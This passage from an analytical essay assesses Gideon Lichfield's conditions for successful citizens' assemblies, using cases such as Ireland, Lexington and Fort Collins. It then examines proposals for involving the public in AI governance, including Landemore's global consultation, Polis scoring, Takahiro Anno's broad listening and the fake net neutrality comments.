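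One of Lichfield's tests is whether a city has some structure for holding another assembly. Lexington now has one, at least for charter reviews. Each of the new reviews will go to a representative group of 36 residents, who will have at most 12 months, according to WEKU (2026). A future council that dislikes assemblies can't simply choose not to hold one for a charter review.

The process also kept the goodwill of at least one member who lost. Shelly Kuhl argued hard against the pay rise and, in her words, "got the big thumbs down". Even so, the assembly advocate Hugh Pope describes her as hugely enthusiastic in *Why isn't everyone doing this?*, his notes on a July 2026 webinar. She had never wanted to talk about politics before the invitation. This is close to what Lichfield means by trusting a process enough to accept a result you dislike, though bitter members would be less likely to speak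 at a webinar for supporters.

### Do his conditions explain the results?

Here is a rough scoring of the cases against his first three conditions:

| Case | Agreed, unsolved problem | Early buy-in | Public awareness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, marriage | Partly | Strong | High | Passed |
| Ireland, abortion | Yes | Yes | High | Passed |
| Ireland, family and care | Weak | Yes | Modest | Both rejected |
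| Tennessee | Yes | No | Some | Little or nothing adopted |
| New York | Yes | Yes | High | Six plans dropped |
| Seattle | Disputed | Yes | Low | About $27 million allocated |
| Fort Collins | Yes | Yes | High by the vote | Passed |
| Lexington | No | Some | Low | All three passed |

The fourth condition, that politicians adopt the assembly's recommendations, is missing because adoption is itself the success to be explained. Public awareness has a milder version of the same problem, since in Ireland and Fort Collins much of it came from the referendum campaigns, after the assemblies had finished.

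Lexington counts against the other conditions because its assembly succeeded despite wonky topics and a low profile, perhaps because the questions were narrow and the council only had to let voters decide. So Lichfield is probably wrong that an assembly needs all of his conditions to get results, though he may be right about what it takes for a country to use assemblies regularly.

The evidence is strongest for buy-in, because the one case that clearly lacked it achieved the least. But that case was in Tennessee, where the legislature was already moving towards looser gun laws and might have ignored even a perfectly prepared assembly. Politicians tend to promise to listen when they already want a way out of a problem, so it is hard to tell whether the promise itself makes a difference. A promise is also not enough on its own. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's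 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but its members later rated his government's handling of them 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Lichfield drew his conditions mostly from successful assemblies, and he would need to compare these with a good number of failures before calling the conditions causes of success. The conditions are still sensible advice for an organiser. A report from the local government managers' association ICMA (2026) likewise says that assemblies work best when the governing body states clearly how it will use the recommendations.

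### Two ways to get buy-in

Lichfield hears two schools of thought on how to get politicians to listen. One is to convince officeholders first that an assembly is in their interest. The other is to build a social movement around an assembly until politicians feel they have to take it seriously. He compares these approaches to two gay rights organisations he remembers from his youth in Britain. One lobbied politicians and the other demonstrated, and he thinks both were necessary.

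Ireland had some of each. In 2011 a group of political scientists ran a pilot assembly, We the Citizens, partly to show politicians that it could work, and the new government had already promised a constitutional convention. A large movement was demanding change on abortion, but it wanted a referendum, and many campaigners suspected that the assembly was a way to delay one. In Seattle, street protests quickly led to funding, but a working process was slow to follow.

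Lichfield doesn't discuss one risk of the movement route, which is that opponents of a cause have good reason to expect a rigged result if its campaigners organise the assembly. The interviewer raised a similar concern, saying that climate activists seemed to use assemblies as a shortcut around democratic institutions. DemocracyNext's *From Projects to Permanence* advises cities to build support across parties before they start, which is easier for a council or a neutral local group than for a protest movement. Trying to persuade officeholders first seems better where they are at all willing. But that leaves out places like Tennessee, where the people who most need persuading have little reason to listen. Lichfield told Riskgaming that it would presumably take some kind of crisis, but Tennessee had just had one.

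### Who accepts the invitation?

Few people who receive an invitation accept it, which is partly why Pope's notes call sortition "still imperfect". Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and 1,748 people volunteered.

Organisers can reduce the resulting bias by balancing on opinions as well as on age or income. Climate Assembly UK matched its members to the public on how worried they were about climate change, and Lexington balanced for political registration, according to CivicLex's *Civic Assembly*. Pay and childcare help people take part who would otherwise have to refuse. A reader of Pope's post suggested requiring everyone in the initial pool to attend a briefing before they decide whether to take part, as some courts do with jurors. None of these measures brings in people who distrust the whole exercise, but self-selection is worse in town halls and in votes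 like Seattle's.

### What happens afterwards?

There is little good evidence on what assemblies change. The political scientists Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018 on assemblies' lasting effects on participants and any effects on other people. They concluded that the evidence for most of these effects was still tentative because few studies had examined each one. A speaker at the 2026 webinar said that many studies show participants becoming better informed and more interested in politics. Another speaker warned that organisers often report these results themselves and seldom check whether they last.

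A 2020 OECD study had follow-up data for 55 deliberative processes and found that in about three-quarters of them, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. This may overstate the assemblies' effect, because governments that act on recommendations are more likely to keep records of doing so, and some would have done the same things without an assembly. Pope is less positive in his summary of the webinar, writing that quick policy change happens but is rare. Both may be true if authorities accept many small recommendations and avoid the ones that would change a policy. The evidence fits reasonably well with Lichfield's own position that assemblies often have little effect unless somebody does the political work first.

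### "Every system can be gamed"

Lichfield expects special interests, which learned to exploit campaign finance, to look for the weak point in whatever comes next, including the reforms he supports. He took this warning from a speaker at a meeting on democratic innovation. In an assembly, special interests could try to influence the wording of the question, the choice of experts or the recruitment of members. In 2018, it emerged that a polling company's recruiter had found seven new members of Ireland's assembly through personal contacts instead of at random. The assembly removed them. They had joined after the abortion votes, and it looked more like corner-cutting than an attempt to rig the assembly, but it showed how much depends on a few people doing the recruitment honestly.

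The main defence is that lobbyists can't know in advance who the members will be, and the members have no campaigns to fund or seats to lose. Fort Collins added open expert sessions and a separate committee to vet the material. The group that disliked the result there could bypass the assembly with a petition, so it did not need to subvert it.

These defences have held up so far in assemblies that mostly advise on local questions, where a lobby has little to gain from cheating. The more political support an assembly has, the more a company or campaign stands to gain by influencing its recommendation. An assembly whose advice could cost an industry billions would face far more pressure than 20 people in Fort Collins deciding about a bike park.

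## What could citizens' assemblies do about AI?

Lichfield gives assemblies the fairly modest job of advising an elected legislature on one specific question at a time. Suitable AI questions include whether police may use live facial recognition and whether companies may offer chatbot companions to 13-year-olds. Both depend largely on what people are willing to accept, which a cross-section of the public can judge after hearing evidence for a few days. Polls are less useful because, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, they give only broad indications of how people might judge different proposals.

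In autumn 2026, a Brussels assembly of about 65 residents is due to consider the much wider question of how the region can make its digital transition sustainable, fair and accessible to everyone (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). Two specialists from FARI, a Brussels AI institute, advise the members, who then make recommendations to the regional government. This is the advisory role Lichfield has in mind, but the question is so broad that the government could accept most answers without changing much.

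Hélène Landemore wants assemblies to do far more. In her book *Open Democracy* (2020), she proposed large assemblies chosen by lottery that would set the political agenda and make law. Her ambitions for AI are global. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that an assembly independent of governments and AI companies could slow the development of the most powerful models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said development should slow, but neither company can be sure its rivals would slow down too, and the US and China have the same problem with each other.

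Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all keep at it, while any of them could catch a hare alone. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each of two labs, racing is worth 3, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A lab then does better by slowing down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above three in four. The labs lack assurance about each other, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe.

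The argument depends on those payoffs. If racing ahead while the other lab waits is worth 5, each lab should race whatever it expects its rival to do, and no witness can change that incentive. A company hoping to dominate a huge market may well value racing that highly. An assembly of laypeople also couldn't tell whether somebody was secretly training a model, so it would rely on inspectors. Lichfield's more modest version avoids these difficulties, but it leaves national legislatures to deal with a race that crosses borders.

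### The problem of speed

Lichfield faults lawmaking for being slow, but assemblies are slow too. Meetings usually span weeks or months, and organisers also need time to recruit members and prepare evidence. Lexington's voters decided eight months after their assembly finished, and Ireland held its abortion referendum 13 months after its assembly voted on the issue. If a legislature waits for an assembly's advice and then follows its normal procedure, the law will arrive later than it would have without the assembly.

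Lichfield doesn't claim that assemblies would let governments keep pace with technology. On Riskgaming in 2025, he listed faster lawmaking separately from citizen participation, and said he had seen nobody work out how to make lawmaking match the speed of technology. A year later he told That Business of Meaning that AI had made governments even less able to keep up. An assembly can still save time when politicians have avoided a question for years, as they had with abortion in Ireland. It can't save time in this way when a new AI model raises a question that politicians have only just encountered.

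Two proposals from 2026, neither of them Lichfield's, try to get around the problem. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would begin with a global consultation through the chatbots that people already use. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users, so the companies could ask hundreds of millions of people in the same week what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The process would have three tiers:

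- AI models question people individually and turn the answers into a draft set of principles within months.
- People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
- Local and national assemblies take up the main issues, ideally alongside referendums, and a global citizens' assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

If time runs out, the world will still have the draft. Landemore compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but campaigners and governments cite.

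Her evidence that the first tier is feasible comes mostly from AI companies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, that model gave less biased answers than the company's standard model. Later, an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. This shows that a company can collect answers quickly, but not that one conversation with a chatbot is enough for people to form a considered view on who should govern AI, which is a harder question than how they use it.

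Landemore admits that the participants might be unrepresentative, that the models are not value-neutral and tend to understate moral differences between cultures, and that outsiders would struggle to see how millions of answers became one text. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own regulation. Partly for this reason, she wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly, but the companies' models would already have written the first draft.

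Under the other proposal, assemblies stay slow and do only work that can wait. Before anything goes wrong, an assembly considers what society wants from AI, how much risk it will bear and what officials may do in an emergency. When an incident occurs, specialists diagnose it and officials respond within those limits. Afterwards, an assembly reviews whether the officials acted legitimately.

The export controls of June 2026, which took two Anthropic models offline for almost three weeks, show how this might work. An assembly held the year before could have recommended what kind of danger justifies such controls, how long they may last and how soon the government must publish its reasons. The Commerce Department would still have made the decision, and a later assembly could have compared what the department did with the recommendations.

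This is closer to Lichfield's idea of assemblies. It also deals with the problem of speed more convincingly than Landemore's plan, because nobody has to rush a group of citizens through a crisis. But members can't foresee every danger, and if they write limits loosely enough to cover unknown dangers, officials can stretch those limits. A review of a security decision may also need secret evidence, which the government would be reluctant to show to people picked by lottery.

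### "Democracy without the politics"

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks this discussion rests on too narrow an idea of democracy. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter about a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han, he complains that people in AI keep returning to sortition and polite deliberation. He says real democracy is a struggle between organised groups over power and resources, and that good institutions keep this struggle peaceful and reasonably fair.

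Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who discussed the idea that a representative body should resemble the nation as a map resembles the land. Such a body supplies information about the public, but the public hasn't authorised it to decide anything and can't hold it to account, and it has usually disbanded before anyone can complain. Farrell thinks this suits AI companies, which can hand over awkward questions without giving up control. His example is OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic input, which covered how a chatbot should treat public figures or disputed views, but not who decides on new releases or who gets the money.

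Landemore advised that OpenAI programme, which funded 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. She now says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. So an advocate of assemblies and one of their critics are both disappointed with the results.

Lichfield's design addresses Farrell's point about accountability, because elected legislators make the final decision and voters can remove them, but it doesn't address the point about power. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI by striking for almost five months, and an assembly's report would hardly have had the same effect on the studios. Lichfield acknowledges the difficulty in his Futurepolis post on public AI, where he wrote that democratic AI governance depends on companies, funders and regulators "being willing to play ball."

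### Polis and the people who don't use it

Lichfield is also interested in software that lets many more people take part than an assembly can hold, though he prefers the term "tech tools" because he doubts that technology solves anything by itself. One of his examples is Polis, a platform Taiwan has used for public consultations. People write short statements about a problem and vote on each other's. They can't reply to a statement they dislike, so the best way to win support is to write a better one. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

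In a hypothetical consultation on ride-hailing apps, votes split 100 participants into a group of 70 and a group of 30. Polis multiplies the share who agree with a statement in one group by the share who agree with it in the other, apart from a small correction for low numbers of votes.

| Statement | Group of 70 | Group of 30 | All participants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the apps | 63 agree (90%) | 3 agree (10%) | 66% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
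| Make all drivers insure their passengers | 42 agree (60%) | 18 agree (60%) | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

The ban wins in a simple count, but the insurance rule scores four times as high on Polis. Anyone who wants a high score there has a reason to write something both groups can accept.

The method can find agreement only among the people who use it, which is why Taiwan's narrow user base matters. Suppose the city also has a third group, older residents who never go online, and 90% of them would support the ban and 10% the insurance rule. If they were included, the ban would score 0.081 and the insurance rule 0.036, so the ban would come first.

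Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the Japanese politician Takahiro Anno visited Taiwan's civic technologists and concluded that use of Join, the government's own participation platform, had shrunk. The platform had lost its engineering support and, when Tang left government, its best-known champion.

### Takahiro Anno and broad listening

Anno, another of Lichfield's examples, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as a 33-year-old software engineer and science fiction writer without party backing. Lichfield told Riskgaming that Anno used AI to collect opinions from the web, wrote a platform based on them, put it online for comment and used AI again to group the replies. This is broad listening, the use of AI to gather, group and summarise large numbers of public comments. An AI avatar also answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream.

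Anno came fifth, as Lichfield said, but there were 56 candidates, not 51. He won more than 150,000 votes, which Tang puts at about 2.3% of the total. Yuriko Koike, the governor who beat him, then made him an adviser to the city's technology agency. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Driving Change with AI* says the city used broad listening for its long-term plan, with AI mapping 27,000 opinions as dots and placing similar ones close together.

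Anno later won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025 and founded a party, Team Mirai. In early 2026, the party won nearly four million votes and eleven seats in the lower house, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026).

The party's figures also show that AI makes commenting on policy much easier than influencing it. In 2024 Anno accepted 87 changes to his platform. One, adopted within a day, called for public funding of a vaccine that pregnant women take to protect their babies against RSV, a respiratory virus. Team Mirai later added a chatbot that turns a conversation into a proposed amendment, and its first manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the bot. The party accepted 190 of those sent through the bot, about one in fifty. It also accepted 158 of the roughly 200 that people submitted directly, though some of those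 158 may have been technical corrections by people close to the party.

Anno decides what goes in, and he doesn't treat the comments as votes because he knows his users are self-selected. Before the 2026 election the party received more than 6,000 suggestions, and it still opposed the sales tax cut that the major parties were offering. Voters can hold him responsible for these decisions, which meets Farrell's objection better than an assembly does. But the election results don't show that the listening improved his policies, since people may just have liked a young outsider. Broad listening is good at finding an idea that officials have missed, like the vaccine, but bad at measuring how many people share it. A government could use it to collect ideas and arguments, then have a citizens' assembly weigh them.

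### Fake comments on net neutrality

Lichfield thinks AI could do similar work on Americans' comments on proposed federal rules, by filtering out spam, finding common themes and showing officials where people disagree. He cites the 2017 dispute over net neutrality as a warning. He remembered the Federal Communications Commission receiving 12 or 14 million comments, but it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported.

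"Bots" is also too simple a description of the fake net neutrality comments. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes about 7.7 million of them to one 19-year-old college student and about 8.5 million to a campaign for the broadband industry. Law & Crime reports that the campaign submitted its comments under real people's names and details without their consent. Internet providers had paid marketing firms more than $4 million to collect support, though *AG Report* (2021), in Today's General Counsel, says investigators found no evidence that the providers knew directly about the fraud.

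Sorting comments by theme would not have caught these fake comments, because a comment under a real person's name can make a sensible argument even if that person didn't send it. Today's language models can also word each one differently. An agency would have to check that the named person had sent the comment, which makes it harder to comment anonymously and may put off honest people. Once the agency had removed the fakes, AI would be very useful for sorting the remaining four million or so comments, which would take a full-time reader more than 30 years at one minute each.

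### How much of an assembly can AI do?

AI could also speed up the assemblies themselves. *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a DemocracyNext paper by Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), accepts that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to expand. But it argues that part of their value lies in what members practise there, such as weighing evidence, listening to people they disagree with and reaching a shared judgement. An AI tool can help members do these things or do them in the members' place. The paper thanks Lichfield, among others, for comments on the drafts, but that doesn't make its conclusions his.

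Live translation, for example, lets members argue directly with someone whose language they don't speak. But if a model drafts their contributions or an AI agent debates for them, they get no practice at arguing for themselves. An AI summary can help if a facilitator checks a rough version and gives it to the group to revise. But when organisers hand the group a finished summary of "what you said", practitioners describe a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

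The paper's hypothesis is that decisions are more trustworthy when members exercise these abilities, and it needs testing against assemblies that automate more. If it is right, AI can save time on preparation, note-taking and translation, but much less on members' learning and arguing, so an assembly would still take days of their time.

### What has to change alongside assemblies

Public AI is one of the reforms Lichfield wants alongside assemblies. In his Futurepolis post, he says it would include clean training data that anyone may use and open models that others can adapt. He compares it to Britain's National Health Service, which makes care affordable for everyone, and to the BBC, which is supposed to inform the public and support a healthy civic culture. He concedes that the health comparison is limited, because people tend to see public healthcare as a replacement for private care,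 while public AI would exist alongside commercial AI.

He is less sure who would pay. He told Riskgaming that private investors might contribute, because public infrastructure would free smaller businesses from dependence on the big AI companies, but he called this "tricky". One difficulty is that a business that could use the infrastructure without contributing would have an incentive to let others fund it. His British examples both rely on compulsory payments, the health service on taxes and the BBC mainly on a licence fee. The sums are also large. One estimate put the cost of a "CERN for AI", a shared research centre, at €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. In early 2025 Lichfield noted that a reported European investment of $56 million in an open model was less than a six-hundredth of that.

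Public ownership would not settle how AI models should handle contested subjects. Lichfield wants the models to have democratic values built in, but a government could use the same power to build in its own values. A citizens' assembly could help by recommending how a public model should handle these subjects, provided the model's managers were as independent of ministers as the BBC is meant to be.

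Cities can start smaller. Tokyo is arguably defining its own relationship with AI, although Lichfield told That Business of Meaning that he knew of no municipality that had done so. Its government is developing a platform, based on open-source software, on which staff can build AI applications and share them with other local authorities. This gives the city some control over how it uses AI, although it falls far short of training its own model.

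He also wants a better information environment, with social platforms that divide people less and a way to pay for news. The decline of local news makes it hard for residents to know what their council is doing, let alone an assembly. He suggests that governments would earn more trust by answering people's individual complaints than by advertising their achievements.

Lichfield's list of reforms also includes state capacity. He relies here on Jennifer Pahlka, who has spent years trying to improve how American government uses technology. Pahlka and Greenway (2024) put hiring the right people and firing the wrong ones first among the reforms in *The How We Need Now*. One headline they cite is about a "fast-tracked" power project that took 17 years to win approval. Lichfield stresses procedures and purchasing more than personnel, and said that if Elon Musk had really wanted an efficient government,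 he would have gone after the procedures instead of firing people.

Lichfield's view that participation, state capacity and the information environment have to advance together is more plausible for AI than for local questions. It is too strong for a local question, since Lexington's assembly got results despite its low profile. With AI, a legislature could accept an assembly's recommendation to test powerful models for some danger, then find that its agency has nobody who can run the tests. *Europe 2031*, a forecast that Landemore discusses, describes European regulators who aren't allowed to use the AI tools they are supposed to regulate.
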